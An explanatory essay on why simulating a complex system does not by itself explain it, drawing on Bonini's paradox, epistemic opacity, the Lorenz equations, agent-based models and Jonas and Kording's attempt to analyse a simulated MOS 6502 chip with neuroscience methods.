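# Why simulating a complex system does not by itself explain it

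## What is the difference between simulating a system and understanding it?

A computer simulation is a program that steps a model of a system forward in time to reproduce the system's behaviour. Philosophers use the term "target system" for the real thing the model represents, such as the atmosphere, a brain or a microprocessor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* recounts how meteorologists and nuclear physicists took up the method just after the Second World War, and how a growing list of sciences came to depend on it. Researchers run simulations both to forecast what a system will do and to find out why it does it. A simulation can forecast a system's behaviour correctly without showing researchers why the system behaves that way. Philosophers of science disagree about how much that gap matters, and the dispute now extends to neural networks, whose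 builders can read every number inside them but still struggle to say how they work.

An early example is the detailed simulation of a business firm that Charles Bonini wrote as a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The program simulated decisions such as how much to produce and what prices to charge. Bonini could generate many years of these decisions in a short time, then change the firm's decision rules or its environment and run the program again. The firm was hypothetical, so the output was right only in the sense that the computer worked out what Bonini's rules implied. Because he had written those rules himself, he could not blame missing data or secretive managers for anything he failed to understand. Yet he conceded in 1963 that "we cannot explain completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion". The model was too complex for him to trace behaviour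 through it, so he could not identify the causal mechanism. The admission survives largely because Starbuck, a fellow student who had tried to simulate a firm himself and given up, liked to quote it, as he does in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (2004).

### What a simulation reproduces

A simulation program starts from a list of values for all the model's variables at one moment, calculates the values a moment later, and repeats. If the model's equations describe continuous change, the program must divide time into steps, so its answer only approximates the true solution.

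An emulation is a more ambitious kind of simulation, meant to reproduce a system's behaviour by recreating its internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. For example, an emulator lets a laptop run games written for a 1980s console by imitating the console's chip instruction by instruction.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches its target, either in its parts or in its behaviour. A program that extends a harbour's past tides as a sum of regular rhythms can forecast high water very well without modelling the water, the seabed or gravity. Conversely, a model can copy thousands of parts accurately and still behave very differently from its target because a few connections are wrong.

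Chaotic systems complicate the idea of a match between a simulation and its target. Exact rules fix their behaviour, but tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes differ widely. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, describes this as divergence that is exponential locally while the whole stays within bounds. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) always gives a result between 0 and 1, but a small error in the starting number doubles, on average, at each step. An error of one part in a million therefore becomes about as large as the answer itself after about twenty steps, since 2 to the twentieth power is roughly a million. This is why a simulation of a chaotic system cannot track its target moment by moment for long and can at most match the general pattern.

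A stochastic system has random steps, so one run shows only one of its possible histories. *On Behalf Of Naïveté* describes how hard this makes it to infer causes from output. In 1965 Herman Wold generated series of events from three very simple random models, then tried to tell which model had produced which series. He could not do it from a single series, but with 200 repetitions of 100 events each he could estimate the central tendencies fairly accurately. So a single simulation run, whether or not it resembles the real record, is weak evidence about whether the model works the way the world does.

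### Prediction, explanation and tests of understanding

The harbour also shows that prediction, explanation and understanding are different. Anyone with the tide program can predict high water. An explanation is an account of why the water rises, in this case the pull of the Moon and the Sun on a rotating Earth. A person understands a system if they can say why it behaves as it does, and how it would behave if something changed, without running every case. Someone who understands the tides can say that they would weaken if the Moon were further away. The tide program can't be used to work this out, however good its forecasts, because it was fitted to the harbour's past.

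Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. In 1966 Starbuck spent a couple of weeks working out why the variables in one of his experiments correlated as they did, and arrived at a complete and logical theory. Then he found that his assistant had left out two minus signs early in the analysis. He had been explaining an error, and it had felt exactly like success. This is why people are interested in tests of understanding that a person can fail.

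One test of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* quotes a version from de Regt's later book, in which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as a swarm of molecules can see that heating it in a sealed box makes them strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. De Regt then counts a phenomenon as understood when scientists have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. The reviewer objects that a just-so story might meet all these conditions. That seems right, so the test is better for showing that someone lacks understanding than for showing that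 they have it. Bonini fails the test because he had to perform the exact calculation in full to learn even roughly what his simulated firm would do.

De Regt also holds that intelligibility depends on the skills of the scientists concerned, so simulation could still lead to understanding. A model that baffles its makers at first may become intelligible to them after a year of experimenting with it.

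A more everyday test of understanding is to ask "what if" questions. A child who understands a seesaw knows what will happen if the heavier rider moves towards the middle. Someone with a simulation can answer such questions too, but perhaps only by running it again for each one, which takes money and time. One run of a large model built at Resources for the Future, an American research institute, cost $56 in computer time in 1972, and interpreting it could easily take more than a full day's work. Varying one set of 185 inputs one by one, at a run a day, would have taken about six months, and someone would still have had to work out what the 185 answers had in common.

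A third test is whether anyone can give a description of the system that is much shorter than the system itself. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and replaces volumes of tables of planetary positions. But a short description does not guarantee prediction. Someone can memorise the rule 4x(1 − x) and explain why errors double under it, yet have no idea where the number will be after fifty steps from a roughly known start. So it is possible to understand a system without being able to predict it far ahead, just as someone can use the tide program to predict tides without understanding them.

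The neuroscientist David Marr, in his work on vision, asked for explanation at three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. His example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which gives the amount a shopper owes. Its algorithm is to add digit by digit from the right and carry. Its physical parts may be gears or transistors. A perfect simulation of the gears would fully describe the physical level, but someone who had never heard of addition could watch it for a very long time without realizing that the machine was adding.

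Understanding a system also helps people repair it. Lazebnik (2002), who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, thought his field had stopped making progress even though it was producing about 10,000 papers a year. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, he imagined biologists faced with a broken radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells their method, which is to get a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each, and record what happens to the sound. If the sound stops, the biologist declares that transistor the most crucial component, as *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* summarises the joke. An engineer traces the components and draws the circuit diagram, and can then fix the radio.

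The radio is a good test, but it has limits. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replies that genome editors can already alter living things to order without deeply understanding them, so a successful fix does not prove that the fixer knows why it worked. The comparison may also be unfair to biologists, since radios, unlike cells, come with an instruction manual, as Schultz (2023) points out in *Learning Biology from the Radio*. Brown also treats the circuit diagram as both an understanding of the radio and enough information to reproduce its function. A reader trained in electronics does get both from the diagram, because a radio has only a few dozen parts. But a patient copyist could build a working radio from the same diagram without knowing what a tuner is for, and with a billion parts the engineer would be in much the same position as the copyist.

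All of these are tests of people. A running simulation does not pass any of them on its makers' behalf.

### Bonini's paradox

Starbuck and his colleague John Dutton turned Bonini's difficulty into a general proposition. They knew the field well. They had spent six years trying to simulate the behaviour of one factory scheduler, and had read and classified 2,034 simulation studies for a history of the method, *Computer Simulation Models of Human Behavior* (Dutton and Starbuck, 1971). The usual quotation, "As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes less understandable", goes back to their anthology *Computer simulation of human behavior* (Dutton and Starbuck, 1971). It is followed by an alternative version, in which a model that grows more realistic becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents".

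People often attribute both sentences to Bonini, but he wrote neither. On page 136 of his dissertation, he made an admission about one model. Starbuck first encountered the problem there, so he named the paradox after Bonini. Starbuck's 2004 essay gives only the version about realism and introduces it as his own phrasing.

The two versions differ. In the version about completeness, every added detail makes a model harder to understand. This is surely too strong, because a model can be baffling precisely because a part is missing, and adding that part can make the rest clear. In the version about realism, the difficulty rises only until the model is as hard to understand as the system itself. The modeller has then done a great deal of work and is no closer to understanding the system. This claim is more defensible and also more damaging, since researchers generally build models to have something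 easier to think about than the world.

Starbuck also describes how modellers end up with simulations they struggle to understand. They write a simulation because the assumptions are too complicated to work through with algebra. The program must run its steps in some order, so they have to choose one even where nobody knows the real order. The output then looks mysterious. They can make the program log its calculations, but the log contains so many tiny steps that making sense of it becomes a data-analysis problem.

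### The argument, and the word "automatically"

Set out in steps, the case against equating simulation with understanding is short:

1. A simulation with enough fidelity to its target system inherits the target's complexity.
2. That complexity is as hard to grasp in the copy as in the original.
3. The program adds layers of its own, such as numerical approximations, compilers and hardware.
4. So to run the simulation is not automatically to understand the target.

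The claim about inheritance holds when a simulation reproduces the system's parts faithfully. It fails when only the behaviour matches, as the tide program shows, but such a program explains even less, so the exception barely weakens the argument. The added layers make the problem worse, but it would exist without them. Even with a flawless computer and perfectly clean code, Bonini would still have had a firm that he could not explain. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the term "epistemic opacity" for not knowing all the elements of a process that matter for judging its result.

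The weak point is the claim that the copy is as hard to understand as the original. The copy may be equally complex, but it is far easier to examine. Bonini could rerun ten years of his firm with one rule changed, which no economist can do with General Motors. A scientist can stop a simulation, inspect any variable, remove a part and put it back. If understanding comes from experiment, a copy that permits unlimited experiments ought to be easier to understand than an original that permits few. Whether that is enough to make it understandable depends on the system and on whether anyone has a good idea of which experiments to run.

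Simulating a system does not automatically explain it, but a simulation can help people find an explanation. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two groups of agents on a chessboard. Each agent was content if a certain share of its neighbours belonged to its own group, and he moved the discontented ones to free squares. Mixed boards became segregated even when the agents had only a mild preference for their own group. Few people would have guessed this from the rule, but the simulation led to an explanation that people can understand without a computer. Each agent that leaves changes the mix for its former neighbours, some of whom then become discontented and leave as well.

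Schelling's model was very simple, as the paradox would lead one to expect, and it leaves open whether real cities segregate for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether reproducing a social pattern explains it or only supplies a possible explanation. Srbljinović and Škunca (2003), in *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes*, report a similar concern, that other forces in the real world may outweigh a mechanism that works well in the computer. They are enthusiastic about the method but accept that its power brings what they call, quoting earlier work, "explanatory opacity". On this view, simulations "must be observed and systematically explored before they are understood". One of their remedies is to start from scratch occasionally and add the theoretical features back one by one.

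Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simulation. The word has a broad sense, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that covers the whole process of choosing a model, running it, examining the output and drawing conclusions about the target. Simulation in this sense often does produce understanding. The argument above concerns the narrow sense, in which simulating a system means running a program that gives the right output.

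### The opposing view

Many scientists and engineers hold that building a thing means understanding it. Lord Kelvin said in the nineteenth century that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory showed that this test is not universal, since quantum phenomena resist mechanical models. That objection does not apply to computer simulation, the modern version of the idea, because a program can follow equations that no machine made of wheels and springs could. Some brain-simulation projects have been based on a similar belief.

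Gaps in a verbal theory can go unnoticed, but a program cannot run until someone has filled them. The builder must state every assumption, which opens each one to criticism, and the computer then works out consequences that the builder may not have foreseen and may not like. When the output is wrong, the builder learns that at least one assumption is wrong, a kind of correction that armchair theorists can go decades without.

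Srbljinović and Škunca note that theories are rarely as precise as a program needs, so modellers fill the gaps with "stipulative patches", assumptions drawn from common sense to make the program run. The program may then work because of the theory or because of the patches, and the fact that it works does not show which. Starbuck adds that modellers can keep adjusting their assumptions until the computer produces the kind of output they wanted. Someone who builds a model that way may still not understand the system.

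To test the builder's claim, we need cases where people have a copy of the system and others can check what they learned from it. A microprocessor is the fairest test, because its engineers already know how it works. Brains and the climate are harder tests, and builders have put far more work into copying them.

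## Why can a computation whose every step is known stay opaque?

Bonini wrote every rule of his simulated firm himself and still could not explain what it did. Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for this difficulty in a 2004 book. He wrote that the path from a simulation's starting state to its final state is opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements".

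Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. A short program is opaque to someone until they work through it. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of creature they are, they could never know all of its relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

A computer that performs 10^15 operations a second completes 10^17 in under two minutes. A person who checked one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 3 billion years. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work, they could finish in about five months, but each would have checked only about 12 million, and none would know how the operations fitted together. In practice, much shorter computations are also too long to check. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrases Humphreys's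 idea as an inability to survey the steps in time to help whoever has to make a decision.

### Checking every step is not enough

The number of steps cannot be the whole problem, because that number depends on how you divide up the computation. Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that you can describe a simulation run as one big calculation that solves some equations, as one calculation for each moment of simulated time, or as billions of additions. If the steps are big, scientists know them, because the results appear in the output. If the steps are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. So it is unclear on either description whether the simulation meets Humphreys's definition of opacity. Beisbart also complains that Humphreys does not explain what knowing a step involves. It might mean knowing the step's result, knowing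 its purpose, or knowing that the result is correct.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a repair as part of their account of why people may trust simulations. They treat a simulation as a long argument from the model's assumptions to its output, and call it opaque if a person cannot survey every step of the justification. They borrow the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in the 1970s by having a computer check more than a thousand configurations, too many to check by hand.

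Beisbart accepts that this version avoids his objection, since no way of dividing up the computation lets a person check all of it. But he thinks it is too narrow. It amounts to saying that people cannot check by hand that a program solves its equations correctly, a task called verification. Engineers have known that for decades, so they test programs on problems with known answers instead.

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. Suppose a variable rises above 1 at a certain step because, one step earlier, it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan knows all of these values, but she may not know that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the earlier values had been different.

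Susan can find the reason for any step by looking up the rule for it. If she did this for every step, she would have a billion small reasons, but she still couldn't say in general why the simulation came out as it did.

Beisbart's own definition starts from the ordinary meaning of "opaque". A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and run it for the first time find it hard to know and understand why it produces its results. Opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, much as brittleness is a disposition to break. It comes in degrees, and people can sometimes overcome it.

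Someone can know why a result came out as it did without understanding why, as one of his examples shows. In one study, the British Met Office's climate model HadCM3 predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Explaining this number by the physics of the computer's circuits, or by the sequence of computations, would involve far too much detail for a person to know. But a scientist can know the model's starting state, its equations, and that the program solves them well enough, and so can know, in a thin sense, why the answer was 0.44 metres. To understand why, the scientist would also have to say how the number would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would bring it down to 0.32, and nobody can work that out by thinking about the equations.

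Scientists can change the clouds in the model and run it again, which Beisbart agrees helps, but this takes a lot of computing time. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one kind of processor to simulate a single month, so a run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. Scientists can learn from repeated runs which way a result will move, but often not how far. Beisbart also cites a group of climate scientists who varied the settings of their ocean model and found that its heat uptake and the global temperature changed only a little. They wrote that their next step would be to understand why.

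That last example is more persuasive than the point about computing time, since faster computers shorten runs but do not explain the results. Beisbart's definition is limited, though, because it measures how hard a simulation is to understand on the first run and so leaves out the skill people gain with practice. De Regt's account allows for that skill.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person trying to understand it, and that better abilities would not remove it. Lost information is one possible cause. The rule 4x(1 − x) gives 0.64 from both 0.2 and 0.8, so if a program keeps only its latest value, even a perfect reasoner who sees 0.64 cannot tell which number came before. Changing the program to record its earlier values would solve this problem.

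In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman blames opacity on developers who neglect good software engineering. Messy code surely makes opacity worse, but people also struggle to predict what some one-line programs will do, even though these have nothing to tidy up.

### When there is no shortcut

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls the large-scale behaviour of such programs weakly emergent, because it follows from the rules of the parts but people can derive it only by simulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has powers over its parts that nobody could explain by the parts, even in principle. In weak emergence, the parts fully determine the behaviour, but there are so many of them, interacting in so many ways, that people have to "crawl the causal web", as Bedau puts it, to find out what will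 happen.

Humphreys adds that people often need new concepts to describe what emerges. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. These are properties of the water as a whole, so they do not appear in a list of where each molecule is. Physicists can look for them only because they already have the concepts, and people studying a new simulated system may have to invent the concepts they need.

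The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has a related idea, computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if no method can find its result with much less work than carrying it out. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, since an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between. Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions held. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a growing triangle whose middle column looks random. Wolfram conjectured that no quick method can work out the colour of a cell far down that column.

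Even if he is right, people can still understand some things about Rule 30. You can know an exact fact about the millionth row, and why it is true, without being able to write out the row. After a million steps the pattern is exactly 2,000,001 cells wide, with a black cell at each end. You can work this out without running anything, because the white cell just outside each end always has a black cell on its inner side and a white one on its outer side. The rule turns that cell black at both ends, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step.

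We don't normally expect people to work out a system's exact state before we say they understand it. People understand why heating a sealed gas raises its pressure, for example, without ever having tracked a molecule. By that standard, we can understand a system even when there is no shortcut to its exact state. Still, the width of a triangle is not much to know about Rule 30, and a sceptic could say that all the interesting behaviour is in the part with no shortcut. A better test would be a system that is just as unpredictable, but whose interesting behaviour someone has explained.

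### The Lorenz equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published one in 1963. His equations are a drastically simplified model of convection, the circulation that starts when you heat a layer of fluid from below. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, derived them from a larger system by Barry Saltzman, who had noticed that in some cases all but three of his variables died away while those three kept fluctuating irregularly. The three equations are:

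- X′ = −σX + σY
- Y′ = −XZ + rX − Y
- Z′ = XY − bZ

The mark after a letter means its rate of change. X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z is how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. σ compares the fluid's viscosity with how well it conducts heat, b depends on the shape of the circulating cells, and r measures how strongly the fluid is heated. Lorenz set σ to 10, b to 8/3 and r to 28. With these values of σ and b, steady circulation becomes unstable once r passes about 24.74, so at r = 28 even the smallest disturbance to it grows.

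Lorenz ran his simulation for 6,000 steps. Each step requires roughly 40 additions and multiplications, so one person doing one operation a second could check the entire run in about three days, yet the output was still baffling. The variable Y swung back and forth more and more widely until about step 1,650. After that it changed sign at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing, sometimes after two, three or more.

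The system is also chaotic, so its exact states can't be predicted far ahead. Lorenz proved that a system's path must be unstable in this way if it stays within bounds, never repeats and has no temporary behaviour left.

But Lorenz noticed that the path spiralled outwards around one of the two states of steady circulation, then crossed over and spiralled around the other. It seemed to cross only after it had passed a certain distance from the centre, and how far past it went seemed to determine how many circuits it would make on the other side. He guessed that a single number from each circuit might be enough to predict the same number for the next. He chose the highest value of Z in each circuit and plotted each peak against the next one.

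The points fell on one curve, shaped like a tent with its tip above 38.5 on the horizontal axis. If a peak is below about 38.5, the next one is higher and the system stays on the same side. If a peak is above 38.5, the system crosses over, and the higher the peak, the lower the next one. In one part of Lorenz's printout, Z peaked at 42.3 and the system crossed. It then made three circuits, with peaks of 35.7, 37.1 and 39.5, and crossed back because the last was above 38.5. After an exceptionally high peak of 45.0, the next was 32.4, and the peaks took eight circuits to pass 38.5 again. The sign changes are irregular because the peaks climb towards the threshold at varying speeds and then drop back by varying amounts.

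The curve also explains why long forecasts fail. Lorenz replaced it with an idealised tent of two straight lines, with each peak M between 0 and 1. The next peak is 2M if M is below ½, and 2 − 2M if M is above ½. An error in M therefore doubles with every circuit, just as errors double on average under the rule 4x(1 − x). In the printout, for example, two circuits on the same side had peaks near the tip, at 38.3 and 38.8. The system stayed on that side after the lower peak and crossed to the other side after the higher one.

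Some starting values do give a repeating pattern. If M is 2/7, the next peaks are 4/7 and 6/7, and then 2/7 again, so the system makes two circuits on one side and one on the other for ever. But only fractions lead to repetition, and almost no numbers between 0 and 1 are fractions. A tiny error also keeps doubling until the pattern is gone. Regular behaviour is therefore rare in this system.

One number per circuit is enough because the system's states get squashed into extremely thin sheets. Lorenz showed that any small cloud of neighbouring states loses volume at a constant rate, σ + b + 1. With his values, it shrinks to about a millionth of its volume in a hundred steps. The cloud flattens rather than shrinking to a point, and on a thin sheet the height of a peak fixes almost everything else about the state, apart from which side the system is on.

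We understand this system fairly well, even though it has no known shortcut to its exact states. Someone who has seen the curve can say, without a computer, why the circulation reverses irregularly, what tends to happen after a high peak, and why nobody can forecast far ahead. The lack of a shortcut therefore does not always prevent understanding.

However, Lorenz found the curve by running the simulation, looking at its output and having an idea about what to plot, not by deriving it from the equations. He remarked that someone who had never seen the equations could use the plot to make predictions. In *A Description of the Lorenz Attractor at High Prandtl Number*, McGuinness and a colleague later set out to derive an approximate formula for the curve in a limiting case where the behaviour can still be chaotic. Lorenz's discovery supports the view that simulation leads to understanding,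 since without the run he would have had nothing to plot. But the run alone gave him a column of numbers, and he needed his idea about what to plot to turn them into an explanation.

The curve explains the three equations but not the weather. According to a Caltech description, the model allows the fluid to move in only two dimensions, lets it slide freely along the top and bottom plates, and replaces the side walls with a repeating pattern. Lorenz warned that the solutions would not resemble those of the fuller equations once convection became strong. It also helped that his model had only three variables, because a model with a million may have no such curve.

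### Growing a pattern

The social scientist Joshua Epstein gives simulation a much larger role in explanation. His slogan for agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow simple local rules, is that if you haven't grown something, you haven't explained it. Growing a social pattern means giving the agents plausible rules, letting them interact and seeing the pattern appear. In Sugarscape, which Epstein built with Robert Axtell in the 1990s, agents with different eyesight and metabolisms move around a grid collecting sugar. After a while, a few are rich and most have little.

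When a simulation on a grid produces inequality from small differences between simulated people, it does show that such differences can be enough. A theorist who only claims that inequality arises this way has not shown that.

But it shows only that one set of causes is sufficient, and there may be many others. Suppose a thousand people start with a hundred coins each, and at every turn a random person who still has a coin gives one to another random person. Eventually a few of them are rich and many are poor, although they do not differ in eyesight, metabolism or anything else. Since both models produce inequality, we can't tell from that result which of them, if either, describes a real country. To find out, someone has to compare the mechanisms with evidence about how people there gain and lose money.

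Epstein accepts this. His slogan means that growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, and he denies that it is always enough. But even the claim of necessity looks too strong. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because someone with fifty friends appears in fifty people's lists of friends, while someone with one friend appears in only one. We can explain this social pattern by counting, without simulating anybody. Epstein could fairly answer that counting does not explain how people came to have so many or so few friends, but that is a different question.

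### Whether any of this is new

Frigg and Reiss argue in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that philosophers have overstated the novelty of simulations, which raise few if any new philosophical problems. In their view, a simulation's results raise two questions. One is whether the computer has solved the equations accurately enough, which is a matter for mathematicians. The other is whether the equations represent the target system well, which scientists who work with pencil and paper have always had to ask.

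Frigg and Reiss give the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation you can solve on paper, but you need a computer once the hinge is free. The symbols still stand for the same angles, positions and momenta. Frigg and Reiss say that finding a formula for the free pendulum would be an advance in mathematics and would not change how the model relates to the world.

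Humphreys replied that it would change something important, because a formula would remove the opacity between the model and its application. He also rejected as a philosophical fantasy their suggestion that nothing would be lost if a future computer could calculate all the states instantly. A weather model that takes a million years to run cannot predict tomorrow's weather, whatever it could do in principle. Humphreys argued that computational science is new because it makes people less central to acquiring knowledge, and that philosophers miss this if they ignore what people can do in practice.

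Humphreys is right about practice, but he expects too much of formulas. The rule 4x(1 − x) has a helpful one. It lets you jump straight to any step, and its factor of 2 to the power n shows where the doubling of errors comes from. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found an exact solution for three bodies moving under gravity, in the form of an infinite series. By one estimate, astronomers would need about 10^8,000,000 terms to get a useful answer from it, and the solution has not made the motion any less opaque. This fits Beisbart's account better than Humphreys's, because a formula reduces opacity only when it helps someone see why things happen.

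The neat division between mathematics and representation is also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modellers sometimes choose their equations to cancel the errors that come from dividing time and space into steps. It is then hard to say which equations the computer was supposed to solve.

Frigg and Reiss do concede one new difficulty. If a model that scientists can solve on paper disagrees with the data, and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be wrong. But if a simulation disagrees with the data, the error may be in the assumptions, the method of calculation or both, and the scientists may not know where to start looking. Even if the simulation agrees with the data, two errors may have cancelled each other out, and they may not do so when someone uses the model for something new.

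## What happened when neuroscience methods were tried on a perfectly simulated chip?

Neuroscientists who invent a way of analysing brain recordings have no known answers to check its results against. Jonas argues in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the problem is circular. Researchers lack the data to tell whether an algorithm is useful, and they can't tell whether the data will be useful because they have no way to test the algorithm. One way to test such methods is to try them on a complex system that people already understand. The neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a simulated computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They recorded everything that happened inside the chip, analysed the recordings as if they had come from a brain, and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

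### The chip and its copy

The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975 and used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran the Atari games console. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off.

A group called Visual6502 had already built a simulation of the chip. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wires and transistors, partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a complete wiring map, equivalent to a connectome, which maps every connection in a nervous system. They used it to write a program that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. The simulation was exact enough to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

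The people who copied the chip had to know how a transistor behaves. They also had to know enough electronics to infer from the surrounding circuits where another 1,018 transistors must be, because their photographs did not show the relevant layer. But in principle they could have built the simulator without knowing how a processor carries out a program.

Even the faster version that Jonas and Kording used ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the chip in the console ran at over a million. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the "behaviour" in the study was each game starting up without a player.

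### The known answer

Computer science students learn that a processor repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect two registers, small stores that hold one byte each, to the arithmetic logic unit. That unit adds the numbers, the result goes to a register or memory, and the cycle starts again.

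These parts have parts of their own. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of adders for single bits. A one-bit adder adds one column of binary digits. Given 1 and 1, it outputs 0 and carries 1. It is built from logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. Each gate consists of a few transistors. Someone who knows how these parts fit together can explain how thousands of transistors do arithmetic while thinking about only a few at a time. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

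### Sorting and breaking transistors

They started with the wiring map. They had earlier written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by how they connect, and run it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One group contained transistors that store a value between clock ticks. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn on into off. Another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. In a brain, such groups would suggest different types of cell, but the chip has only one type of transistor, and the groups reflected each transistor's place in the circuit. This was a partial success, since inverters and storage are real features of the design. But the algorithm does not label its groups, so only someone who already understood the circuit could say what they were for.

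Next they imitated brain lesions. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of the game. They found that 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Disabling certain transistors stops only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions that any program might use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first frame. Breaking a transistor needed for subtraction would then stop only Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might need it too.

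The harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. A transistor that matters only later in the game would count as unnecessary, and forcing a transistor on is different from removing it. The result therefore doesn't prove that the chip could work without those 1,565 transistors.

### Recording the chip at work

Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line, and call the graph a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neural spike, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The five whose curves they published had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and probably switched at different rates in different stages of the game. *Downstream network transformations dissociate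 neural activity from causal functional contributions* reports the same difficulty in artificial neural networks, where a unit's activity may not indicate what it contributes to the result.

The researchers then looked for transistors that switched together. In a sample of 64, most pairs were hardly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. In the chip, it arose from very simple interactions between transistors. A clock signal that keeps the whole chip in step may be part of the reason.

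The researchers also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as an electrode or a brain scanner picks up the combined activity of many cells. The averages looked a lot like brain signals, with different rhythms in different regions. The strength of the rhythms also varied with frequency roughly according to a power law. Neuroscientists often take this as a sign that a brain is near a tipping point, but there is little reason to think that a processor is near one. The rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

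They looked for causes with a method called Granger causality, which counts one signal as a cause of another if the first signal's past improves a forecast based on the second signal's own past. But a signal can help forecast something without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm. The method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether a result was zero. But for Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Nobody could have told the true findings from the false ones without the chip's design to compare them with.

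Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as combinations of six patterns, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. This was the best result in the study, but an analyst who didn't already know what the 25 signals did couldn't have interpreted the patterns this way. The matches also didn't explain how the chip performs operations such as addition.

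### Why more data would not have helped

Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip and complete, noise-free data, and they could repeat any experiment. The methods they used still did not recover the chip's organisation. Recording more transistors could not have helped, because the data already covered all of them.

Perhaps more worrying for neuroscientists, many of the results closely resembled results from real brains. The chip showed tuning curves, weak correlations and regional rhythms, but these revealed little about how it worked. Finding the same patterns in a brain is therefore weak evidence that anyone has discovered how the brain works, though the patterns may still be meaningful there.

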